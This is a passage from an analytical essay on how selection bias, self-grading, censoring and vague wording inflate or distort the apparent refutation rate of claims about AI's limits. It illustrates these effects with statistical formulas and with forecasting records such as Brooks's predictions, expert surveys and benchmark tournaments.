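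Dreyfus treated the story of the computer's triangle proof similarly. Ross Ashby, who praised the proof in a review, had said it was so simple that one could write it in about three lines. Dreyfus cut that part from the quotation, then mocked Ashby for getting excited about something trivial.

The story also contained a more basic error, which exaggerated what the machine had done. According to Papert, no computer had found the proof. In 1956 Minsky proposed some rules for a geometry program, and before the program was written, people tried the rules by hand on the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Following the rules, they compared the triangle ABC with itself read the other way round, as ACB. Side AB equals side AC and the angle at A is shared, so the two readings match, and the angles at B and C are equal. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested"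 became "a program generated", and then "a computer invented". Ashby credited Herbert Gelernter's program, but Papert says the published descriptions of that program never mention the theorem. Papert was a close colleague of Minsky's, but he refers readers to Minsky's own published account.

It is harder to judge authors who narrow their own claims, because they may be correcting a real misreading. Dreyfus later stated that he had never called the achievements of AI impossible. Armstrong and colleagues dismiss such reinterpretations and insist that the 1965 paper strongly suggests progress was bounded. They are too strict on one point, because Dreyfus had limited his claim to digital computers before he lost to MacHack. Papert quotes an article by Dreyfus that was already in press at the time. In it, Dreyfus explains that he is not arguing that no computer could be intelligent, since the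 brain is an information-processing device and is obviously intelligent. His claim is only about digital computers, but digital computers still refuted it.

Forecasters who expected too much of AI also grade their own predictions generously. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009, and he later counted 86% of them as correct. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", even though a prediction for 2009 counted if it had come true by 2011.

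The gap doesn't have to mean dishonesty. Kurzweil knew, or believed he knew, what he had meant by each prediction, and the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's study believed the same about their own numbers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks faces the same temptation when he regrades his dated forecasts each year. Outside graders don't fully solve the problem, especially if they know whose claim they are grading and how things turned out. A separate group of volunteers, whose assessment was neither blinded nor randomised, judged 57% of Kurzweil's predictions false or weakly false, compared with 46% in the first group.

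## How much selection can inflate the refutation rate

Even if everyone quoted and graded the remembered claims correctly, those claims could have a far higher refutation rate than limit claims overall. How much higher depends on the retention ratio.

### The odds formula

The relationship is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of refuted claims divided by the number of unrefuted ones. Take N claims, of which a share p has been refuted. If people remember a share r of the refuted claims and a share u of the others, they remember Npr refuted claims and N(1 − p)u unrefuted ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives

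remembered odds = [p / (1 − p)] × (r / u) = true odds × k,

where k = r/u is the retention ratio.

Suppose 30% of all claims about AI's limits have failed, so the odds of failure are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If failed claims are 10 times as likely to be remembered as the others (k = 10), the odds among remembered claims are 4.3. About 81% of the claims that people still quote would then have failed.

Only the ratio of r to u matters. The remembered rate would be 81% if people remembered half of the refuted claims and a twentieth of the others, and it would also be 81% if they remembered one in a thousand of the refuted claims and one in ten thousand of the others. In the earlier imaginary set of 200 claims, people still quoted 27 of the 60 refuted claims and 3 of the 140 others, so the ratio, k, was 21.

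The table shows the remembered rate for several true rates.

| True rate | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 77% |
| 30% | 56% | 81% | 93% |
| 50% | 75% | 91% | 97% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 99.6% |

For any k above 1, the gap between the two rates has a maximum of

(√k − 1) / (√k + 1).

If refuted claims are k times as likely to be remembered as other claims, selection can inflate the refutation rate by at most 27 percentage points for k = 3, 52 for k = 10 and 69 for k = 30. For k = 10, the inflation is largest when the true rate is 24%, which appears as 76%.

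The true odds that a claim failed are the odds in the remembered record divided by the retention ratio, k. If 90% of remembered claims failed, the remembered odds are 9 to 1, and the true failure rate is 75% if k is 3, 47% if k is 10 and 23% if k is 30. Anyone who accepts that nine in ten famous limit claims failed, but thinks that most limit claims have not, has to believe that k is above 9, the point at which the true rate is one half.

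The calculation breaks down for a list that admits only failures, because its odds are infinite whatever the true rate is.

Nobody has measured k for claims about AI, so these figures are only illustrations. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* mentions a selection effect but does not estimate its size. For some collections, k could be below 1. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, point out that a conjecture often becomes famous because it has resisted many attempts to prove it. If people collected limit claims in the same way, as challenges that AI had yet to meet, k might be 0.5, and a true rate of 30% would appear as 18%.

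### Retention ratios in scientific publishing

The closest thing to a measured k comes from research on which scientific results get published. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, estimated how much more likely a statistically significant result is to be published than an insignificant one. They used projects in which other teams repeated published experiments. If journals printed everything and both versions of an experiment were the same size, a significant result followed by an insignificant one would be as common as the reverse. When the first pattern is much more common, the ratio between the two shows how strongly journals favor significant results.

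In laboratory economics and psychology, significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. The economics estimate rests on only 18 experiments, and a ratio as low as 12 is within two standard errors of it. For studies of whether minimum wages reduce employment, the ratio was about 3. For studies of deworming and children's weight, insignificant results seemed, if anything, more likely to be published, but the data were too noisy to rule out no selection.

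A simpler comparison also gives a figure of about 30 for psychology. Scheel (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis had a positive result in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 papers that journals had accepted before anyone knew the results. The odds of a positive result were therefore 24 in the first group and 0.79 in the second, a ratio of about 30. This would be a pure retention ratio only if both groups had tested equally plausible hypotheses and produced false positives equally often, which is doubtful.

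Other comparisons give much smaller numbers. *Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* pools studies that followed research projects to see which were published. The odds of publication were 2.4 times as high for significant results when projects were followed from their start, 1.6 times as high when they were followed from a conference abstract, and 1.15 times as high when they were followed from submission to a journal. This suggests that most of the selection happens before editors see a paper, though the last figure comes from only two studies. These figures are odds ratios, which exceed k when many of the projects get published. The difference would hardly matter for limit claims, because people forget nearly all of them.

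Estimates for scientific publishing alone run from about 1 to more than 30, and forgetting an old newspaper column is quite different from rejecting a paper, so we can't take k for AI from these estimates. Still, given their range, a ratio of 10 or 30 is not absurd.

### Claims retold as refuted

So far the calculation assumes that every claim people remember as refuted really was. Suppose instead that people retell a tenth of the unrefuted claims as refuted, and remember these as readily as the real failures. Of 100 claims, 30 have failed and 70 have not, but 7 of the 70 now pass for failures. With k = 10, the remembered odds are

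10 × 37 / 63 = 5.9,

and the remembered rate rises from 81% to about 85%.

The rise is small because the rate was already high, but 7 of every 37 remembered failures, or 19%, would be spurious. Retelling raises the rate much more when few claims have really failed. If none of the 100 had been refuted, 10 would still look like failures. The remembered odds of failure would then be 10 × 10 / 90, so 53% of remembered claims would seem to have failed.

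The one-tenth figure is also invented. Of the five famous claims checked against their original wording, three could not be scored, although people remember them as refuted, but those five were not a random sample.

In medicine, researchers have measured both distortions. Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials they intend to use for approval, so the agency's files include trials that no journal published. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, followed 105 antidepressant trials from those files. The FDA considered 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others, so k is about 2. This selection alone raised the share of positive trials from 50% to 68%.

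The papers on ten of the 25 negative trials then presented them as positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome for a secondary one. That raised the share of published trials that appeared positive to 81%. In five more papers, the abstract concluded that the drug worked although the main result did not show it, which raised the share to 87%. Only 4 of the 77 papers said unambiguously that the drug had done no better than a placebo.

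*Reporting bias in medical research* summarises an earlier count by Turner and colleagues of 74 trials, which de Vries and colleagues later included in their own count. The FDA judged 51% of the 74 trials positive, while the publications presented 94% of the trials they covered as positive. Selection accounts for about half of that increase, since the FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, positive. The rest comes from publications that presented other trials as positive. If something similar happens to limit claims, correcting for forgotten claims without rereading the remembered ones would leave much of the error.

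When selection happens in stages, the effects multiply. De Vries and colleagues also found that positive trials received about three times as many citations as negative ones, 92 against 32. If this ratio applied to the same groups of trials as the publication ratio of 2, k would be about 6 for a reader who found trials by following citations.

### Claims that have not had time to fail

A different error makes the refutation rate understate the share of claims that will eventually fail. A limit claim from 1965 has had 61 years in which an AI system could refute it, while one from 2024 has had two. Statisticians call this censoring, because the observation period ends before any later refutations can be counted.

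Suppose a complete set contains ten limit claims. AI systems refuted four of them, after 2, 3, 5 and 8 years. The other six are still open after 1, 4, 6, 6, 10 and 12 years. The crude refutation rate is 40%. This correctly describes what has happened so far, but it counts the one-year-old claim as though it had survived as long as the other open claims.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) uses the example of a lung cancer trial in which 81% of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69% after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. Those percentages don't show how long the patients stayed well. The median time to relapse was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments.

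The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1958. They meant "death" as a metaphor for any event that may or may not have happened yet, as *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* explains, so the method works for claims as well as patients. Each time a refutation occurs, one counts the claims that are still under observation and unrefuted just before it. If there are n of these and d of them fail, the estimated share surviving is

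new share = previous share × (1 − d/n).

For the ten claims this gives:

| Years after the claim | Claims still under observation | Refuted | Estimated share unrefuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 78% |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 65% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 43% |

The one-year-old claim drops out before the first refutation, so nine claims remain at two years. One of them is refuted then, which leaves an estimated 8/9, or 89%, unrefuted. By eight years only three claims remain, and refuting one multiplies the unrefuted share by 2/3. The estimated share refuted within eight years is therefore 57%, compared with the crude 40%.

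The last step depends heavily on one claim. Without its refutation in year 8, the estimate would be 35%. The method also gives no information about what happens after twelve years, which is a serious limitation for claims that AI will "never" do something.

Kaplan–Meier assumes that censored claims, those that drop out of observation, are as likely to be refuted later as those that remain. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because they are getting worse, which makes the remaining patients look healthier than the whole group. Similarly, if people stopped checking limit claims that looked likely to fail, the estimated refutation rate would be too low.

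Usually, though, a limit claim is censored only because it is recent, so the assumption fails if recent claims differ from old ones. If AI is improving faster now than in the 1970s, the long survival of old claims makes new ones look safer than they are. If critics have moved on to harder tasks as AI mastered the easier ones, new claims look less safe than they are. Both are probably true to some extent, and the two errors need not cancel out.

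Forecasts about mathematical problems ran into the same difficulty. In 2010, two writers in New Scientist used the waiting times for 18 solved problems to estimate that P versus NP had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) A reader objected that they had looked only at solved problems. Hisano and Sornette therefore assembled 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open, and found that a chance of solution of about 1% a year fitted them reasonably well. This rate implies an average wait of 100 years and a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. The problem is still open, which is compatible with either forecast.

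They were dissatisfied with their model because the number of mathematicians had grown and their list probably lacked many conjectures that took only a few years or decades to prove.

Some claims that count as open may also have been refuted already. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier. In a small set, one such mistake can change the estimated rates a great deal. If a system had refuted the ten-year-old claim above in year 7 without anyone noticing, the correct crude rate would be 50% instead of 40%, and the estimate for eight years would be 78% instead of 57%.

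The Kaplan–Meier estimator does not correct for selective memory. If k is above 1, applying it only to still-quoted claims about AI's limits would overestimate how quickly claims fail, because the count of claims still under observation would omit too many open ones.

### Claims that nobody can score

Unscorable claims also make the refutation rate uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 limit claims, 30 are refuted, 25 are open and 45 are unscorable. Leaving out the unscorable claims gives a refutation rate of 30 out of 55, or 55%. This is a fair estimate for all 100 only if clearer versions of the unscorable claims would have failed as often as the others.

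Statisticians call data that are missing in this harmless way "missing at random". The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside well-run experiments and recommends starting with no assumption. The rate is then 30% if none of the 45 would have failed and 75% if all of them would have. The true rate must lie between these worst-case bounds, which always differ by the share of missing outcomes, here 45%.

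*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) illustrates the method with a survey of homeless people. Researchers interview them once and want to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of them again. The people they can't find may be the ones who moved into a home or whose lives became more unsettled. Interviewing more people in the same way would not narrow the bounds, because more of them couldn't be found again.

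A vague claim may have no correct verdict, unlike a missing person, who either has a home or does not. For limit claims, the bounds show how far the refutation rate could move if graders could choose a reading for each unscorable claim. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, had to make similar choices because Erdős stated some problems ambiguously. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. This makes a problem testable, but the solution then settles Bloom's version. Likewise, a verdict on a limit claim that a grader had made more precise would apply to the grader's version.

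Critics usually complain that worst-case bounds are too wide. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose similar calculations in 1954, later thought the resulting error figures too large to be useful. Manski replies that poor data justify only a wide range, and that stronger assumptions can narrow it but make the result less credible. For example, assuming that unscorable claims would fail no more often than scorable ones would narrow the range to between 30% and 55%. This assumption seems reasonable for hedged claims, which usually rule out less, but less so for sweeping claims that are merely vague.

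The remembered record establishes little on its own. In the imaginary set of 200 claims, people still quote 30, of which 27 have been refuted. Without knowing anything about the other 170, the refutation rate for the whole set could be anything from 13.5% to 98.5%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about k, and people who treat the famous failures as a fair sample assume k is 1.

### What selection leaves intact

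Selection affects how often people hear about refutations, but the refutations still happened. For example, Hofstadter claimed that no program that only played chess would beat everyone, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. That is true however many other claims about AI's limits people have forgotten.

Selection by outcome is also harmless when its strength is known. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend it for studying wars. Their data contain 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in a particular year, and 1,042 of these pairs were at war. A researcher could keep every war and a random 1,042 of the peaceful cases, so that wars make up 50% of the sample. Wars would then be kept at about 291 times the rate of peaceful cases, a retention ratio of 291. Dividing the odds of war in the sample by 291 gives back the true share, 0.34%. The ratio is known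 because someone has counted all the cases.

Some comparisons are still valid when k is unknown, as long as it is the same for both kinds of claim. Suppose 50% of limit claims about language and 20% of those about robots have really failed. The odds of failure are 1 and 0.25, a ratio of 4 to 1. If k is 10, the remembered rates are 91% and 71%, but the odds are 10 and 2.5, which is still a ratio of 4 to 1. So the record can show which kind of claim fails more often, but not how often either kind fails.

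This works only if k is the same for both groups. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease, because the patients also differ in how readily they seek medical care. Similarly, if journalists are more likely to retell a failed claim about language than one about robots, that alone could produce the difference between the two rates.

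Selection can add little to a refutation rate that is already high. If 90% of all claims about AI's limits had been refuted, and refuted claims were ten times as likely to be remembered as the others (a retention ratio of 10), the remembered rate would be about 99%. Someone who took the famous cases at face value would overestimate the true rate by only about nine percentage points.

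## What samples fixed in advance show

Nobody knows how much more likely people are to remember a refuted claim about AI's limits than an open one. A prospective sample avoids this problem because someone writes down a set of claims or tasks before anyone knows how they will turn out. The retention ratio is 1 because the whole set is kept.

Whoever picks the items can still raise or lower the refutation rate. A critic who lists tasks just beyond the reach of current systems will see more of them done than one who lists tasks for the next century. Most prospective sets about AI also consist of tasks or problems, so identifying the limit claims they contain takes some interpretation.

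### Rodney Brooks's dates

The closest thing to a prospective set of limit claims comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say "no earlier than" a given year. A few say "by" a given year, and some say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. Brooks states in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that he has never changed the original wording.

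He limited himself to subjects he knew. He almost predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left that prediction out because he had no experience pricing Bitcoin. His results therefore show how well a careful specialist predicts, and critics in general may do worse.

The three tables contain 53 dates, since some rows have two or three. In August 2026 he retired the tables in a post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which counts 19 dates as still open. That leaves 34 closed. Many of the 53 have nothing to do with AI's abilities (electric car sales, colonies on Mars, what the press will write about). In 18 cases, though, Brooks said that a self-driving vehicle, a robot or a conversational program would not do some job before a certain year. For seven of these the year has arrived, and an eighth is in dispute:

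| Job | Not before | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major US city | 2021 | Held |
| Driverless delivery vehicles in small areas of a major US city | 2023 | Arguable |
| A profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | Held |
| Lab demonstration of a conversational program that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | 2023 | Held |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Held |
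| Lab demonstration of a robot that takes a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 | Held |
| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Held |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary stops in a major US city | 2032 | Disputed |

The delivery claim is arguable because the company Nuro began delivering pizzas in one part of Houston in 2021, in a vehicle with no room for a driver. If only the taxi claim counts as refuted, AI systems have refuted one of the 18 claims, or 6%. If the delivery claim counts too, the total is two, or 11%. Both figures are far below the rate among famous limit claims. The other ten claims have dates from 2028 onwards, and three of those would be hard to score at any date, including the claim that no robot before 2048 will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog.

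Brooks already counts three of the ten claims as correct, although their date is 2028. They concern driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities, robots that give elderly people several kinds of physical help, and robots that deliver parcels inside the door. He is probably right about all three. Waymo, the leading driverless taxi company, expected to be in about ten US cities by the end of 2026 and would then have to add forty more in a year to refute the taxi claim. But a claim that AI won't do something before a certain date can't be confirmed until that date, though events can refute it sooner. A forecaster who scores the safe claims early and leaves the risky ones open will look more accurate for a while.

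A "no earlier than" claim is also easy to satisfy, because it fails only if the event comes too soon, not if it comes late or never happens. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to check them off as "having been not wrong". He did worse when he gave a latest date. He expected more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026 and conversational programs with long-term context in general use in 2025, and by his own account neither happened. He also predicted that some major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, which he says is "in grave danger". Overall, he thinks he was a little too optimistic, though many readers in 2018 had thought him a pessimist.

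Brooks also keeps a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his grading none had come true, even late. This repeats the pattern of missed deadlines, though the result depends on Brooks's strict definition of self-driving.

### The taxi claim and self-grading

The disputed item depends on that idea. In 2018 Brooks wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in just part of the city. He added that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already pick up and drop off passengers this way. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had "a service that looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. By November 2026, according to Fortune, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

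He doesn't accept that this makes him wrong. He has a special grade, "hemming and hawing", for developments that resemble what he said would take much longer but differ from what companies had promised. His first example is Waymo. He also seems to count the taxi claim as closed, because his count of the open dates on self-driving cars is correct only if it excludes that claim.

His main reason is that people help the cars. Waymo has agents whom passengers can call, and other staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. It also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, but some requested confirmation from a human first, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions.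 Brooks argues that in 2018 everyone took "driverless" to mean a car that never needed such help.

A strict scorer would point out that the claim was about "driverless" cars, and nobody drives these cars. A person who responds to a car's request for advice is closer to a dispatcher than to a driver. SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of automation Brooks appeals to, has treated remote advice as compatible with driverless operation since its 2021 revision. Brooks could fairly answer that this revision came three years after his claim and is another case of a definition changing to suit the industry.

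His other reason is that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own door. This has better support in the original claim, which specified "arbitrary" stops and used Uber as the standard. But if the claim holds only because a rider has to walk half a block, it has failed in every respect that made it interesting.

The August post makes Brooks's position harder to defend. For the claim about 50 cities, he relaxes his definition and allows services in which a remote human can intervene. This makes the claim easier to refute, but the concession risks little because 50 cities by the end of 2027 is out of reach anyway. The same concession for the 2032 claim would leave him with only the half-block, so it is probably fairest to call that claim refuted.

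Ray Kurzweil graded his own optimistic forecasts generously, and Brooks, a pessimist, does the same here with one of his. But Brooks is much more open about it. He reprints the claim every year with his reasons for the grade, so readers can judge it for themselves.

The next round of grading will be harder. In 2025 he made five new predictions for the decade to 2036. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands". He adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so the grade will depend largely on judgment. He also expects companies to put wheels on humanoid robots and still call them humanoid, so he will again have to decide whether a changed product counts.

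### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts collected a larger set of forecasts by surveying machine learning researchers about the future of their field. It asked them in how many years each of 32 narrow tasks would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to.

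Levermore (2023) scored the answers in February 2023. He estimated that the median researcher had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that AI had done ten. Some judgements were close, and his 90% interval runs from 7 to 15. He counted only what laboratories had shown in public, so he may have missed feasible tasks that nobody had attempted.

Nobody in the survey had to say that AI could not do something. But if the median researcher gave a task less than an even chance by a certain date, that implies a mild limit claim: AI probably won't be able to do this by then. Splitting the 32 tasks on this basis, with Levermore's own rough figures for the expected numbers, gives a less flattering picture than the totals:

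| Median forecast for the scoring date | Tasks | Expected | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 24 | about 4 | 6 |
| 50% or more | 8 | about 5 | 4 |

AI therefore refuted a quarter of the implied limit claims, compared with about a sixth expected from the researchers' own probabilities. The six tasks that AI achieved early included transcribing speech, writing Python code and making a video from a photograph. Among the eight tasks that researchers thought likely, AI had not folded laundry as well as a person, beaten the best players of StarCraft and Angry Birds on the survey's terms, or mastered Atari games after twenty minutes of play. These overestimates nearly cancelled out the underestimates.

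Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability that a forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. If they had expected every task to take half as long again, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27, and if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor, 0.29. Levermore concludes that they did fairly well.

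The researchers forecast the overall pace well, but it is less clear that they knew which tasks would come first. Spreading their expected total evenly, with a 29% chance for each of the 32 tasks, would have scored about 0.215, practically the same as their actual forecasts. But Levermore rounded many of their probabilities down, which he thinks penalises them unfairly, and when he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31.

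The wording of the question also affects the answer. When researchers were asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, they said in ten years, but when asked how likely it was within ten years, they said 27.5%. Only the second answer implies a fairly confident claim that AI would be unable to write such a song by 2026.

When Levermore wrote, the median date by which the researchers gave AI an even chance of success had passed for nine of the 32 tasks, one of them too recently to count in his scoring. By mid-2026, ten years after the survey, it had passed for 28. The other four tasks included matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for students. The researchers gave that an even chance by about 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the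 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, too recently to be scored over as long a period. The median researcher still expected AI to write good, simple Python code only around 2027, but Levermore marked that task as done a few months later. In a further survey in 2023, researchers gave earlier dates for most of the tasks. They seem to have revised their expectations only after AI systems had exceeded them.

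### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues organised the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered money for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models generally do better. The organisers awarded prizes to eleven entries, choosing the tasks because models were failing them in this unusual way.

One winner, Hindsight Neglect, describes bets and asks whether the person was right to take them. In the examples before the question, good bets win and bad bets lose, but the question itself describes a bad bet that happened to win. Larger models were more likely to answer that the person was right to take it, because they followed the examples' pattern of judging bets by their results. Another winner, Memo Trap, asks for a famous saying with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to give the usual one.

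Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then ran all eleven tasks on PaLM and published the results in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022). PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again at the largest size. On a seventh, it rose with size, and on the other four it still fell. Within months, 64% of the trends had stopped or reversed.

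The organisers had not claimed that the trends would continue for ever, and scores may still be low after a curve turns upwards. The reversals do refute a conclusion that other people might have drawn from the contest, that bigger models would keep getting worse at these tasks. The exact percentage means little because it comes from only eleven tasks and a single new model.

Later results offer limited support for the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered every question in Hindsight Neglect correctly. However, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, describes new examples of the same kind, tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason, for instance because irrelevant details distract them. A contest in any year could probably collect new tasks that models fail, and later models would probably pass many of them.

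### Forecasts of AI benchmarks

In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict how fast AI would improve on standard tests. Its tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 were experts on the subjects in question. The institute published a scoring in 2025. The table shows the probability that each group had given, on average, to what AI actually achieved by the middle of that year:

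| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

As the last row shows, the superforecasters thought AI would almost certainly not reach a gold-medal score by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached one in July 2025. This is the best evidence from prospective samples that limit claims can fail often even when the people making them are careful and have no reputation as critics to protect. The superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts on the tournament's other subjects, so they weren't simply bad at forecasting.

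There are only four questions, though, and two are about mathematics. The improvement of large language models drove all four results. If the outcomes had an average correlation of 0.5, the four would carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones. The institute also chose well-known tests with room for improvement, which are the tests companies work hardest to pass. A question about robots in care homes would have had a different answer. A forecast of 2.3% becomes a claim that something cannot happen only if someone rounds it down to zero.

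### Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus has bet Miles Brundage that AI will not manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, which is in effect a limit claim. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024. The loser will give money to a charity the winner picks, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does.

At those stakes the bet is fair to someone who puts the chance of success at p, where

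p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000,

which gives p = 91%. Brundage's real confidence may have been lower, because both men promised to give the money away whatever happens. The result decides only who chooses the charity.

The terms handle some problems in the other sets well. A panel of judges decides, so neither man grades himself. A task also counts if AI could do it with modest resources, say a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. This avoids the problem Levermore faced of tasks that were feasible but had not been done. But the judges have broad discretion, and they will need it to interpret phrases like "Pulitzer-caliber".

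The threshold of eight matters as much as the tasks do. The bettors describe four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film, two as needing expert ability, and four as at the limit of what the most capable people can do. Even if AI manages the first six, Brundage needs two of the last four: prize-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays, Nobel-level discoveries, and the translation of published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus could therefore win even if AI did seven of his ten tasks, and the bet would then count in the refutation rate as one claim that held.

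The bet has about a year left, and two of the hardest tasks look much more reachable than at the end of 2025, when by Taylor's scoring no single system could do more than four of the ten. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that when OpenAI released papers on 372 open mathematical problems in October 2026, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. That is close to the proof task, but the bet requires translating other people's proofs, and Marcus and Brundage have since narrowed the test to twenty suitable papers, all of which the system must get right. In November 2026 an Anthropic employee proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. For that to count towards the discovery task, the judges would have to accept that mathematics is science and that the employee's part was "little or no human involvement".

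### Open problems in mathematics

The largest samples fixed in advance come from mathematics, where people write problems down long before anyone solves them and it is usually clear when one is solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a blog post by djbinder (2026), found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most solved in a single year was four.

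For comparison, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated from conjectures on Wikipedia that a notable one has a half-life of about 100 years, with a warning that various biases probably distort the figure. At that rate, the number one would expect to fall in six months out of 100 is

100 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 0.35.

The actual number was about ninety times larger. Anyone who used a century of data to predict how long these problems would stay open would have been badly wrong, because the rate changed.

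djbinder's ranking could depend on which problems were solved, because it orders problems by how often papers mention them, and a solution prompts a burst of papers. If those papers count towards the ranking, some problems are in the top 100 partly because they were solved, and the figure of 32 is too high. The effect is probably small for problems that mathematicians have discussed for decades, since a few months of extra mentions hardly change their totals, and larger for problems near the bottom of the list. It would disappear if the count of mentions stopped in May 2026, before the six months began.

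A changing list can also mislead in the opposite direction. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. The edition of October 6, 2026 contains no solved problems, only ones that are open, partly solved, disputed or under review, because the site lists solved problems from earlier editions separately, at their old ranks. Yet Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release that week included proofs for 90 of the top 500. Both counts are correct, but only the second is evidence of how fast AI solves such problems.

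OpenAI's release gives the number of problems its model tried, which is rare for a company announcement. The model tried about 4,000 open problems, and the company published results on 372. Of these, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The published full solutions therefore number about 234, or 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others. A lucky counterexample is sometimes enough to settle a conjecture, but these made up only 21% of the release. djbinder found a similar share, a fifth, among AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems.

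The more famous the problems, the higher the share solved: 6% of OpenAI's 4,000, 18% of the top 500 and 32% of the top 100. One would expect famous problems to be harder, but the rates reflect different amounts of effort. OpenAI's model spent roughly three hours of ordinary computing on each published result, with some exceptions such as its work on the zeta function. A problem on djbinder's list counts as solved if anyone solved it by any means, and every laboratory wanted to solve the famous ones.

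The standard for crediting a solution to AI also varies. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems, 50 by July 2026, that its compilers chose for their interest to mathematicians and deliberately not for their difficulty for AI. A looser scorer would have counted one solution that Epoch AI declined to credit to AI because an author said it was practically impossible to separate the human and machine contributions.

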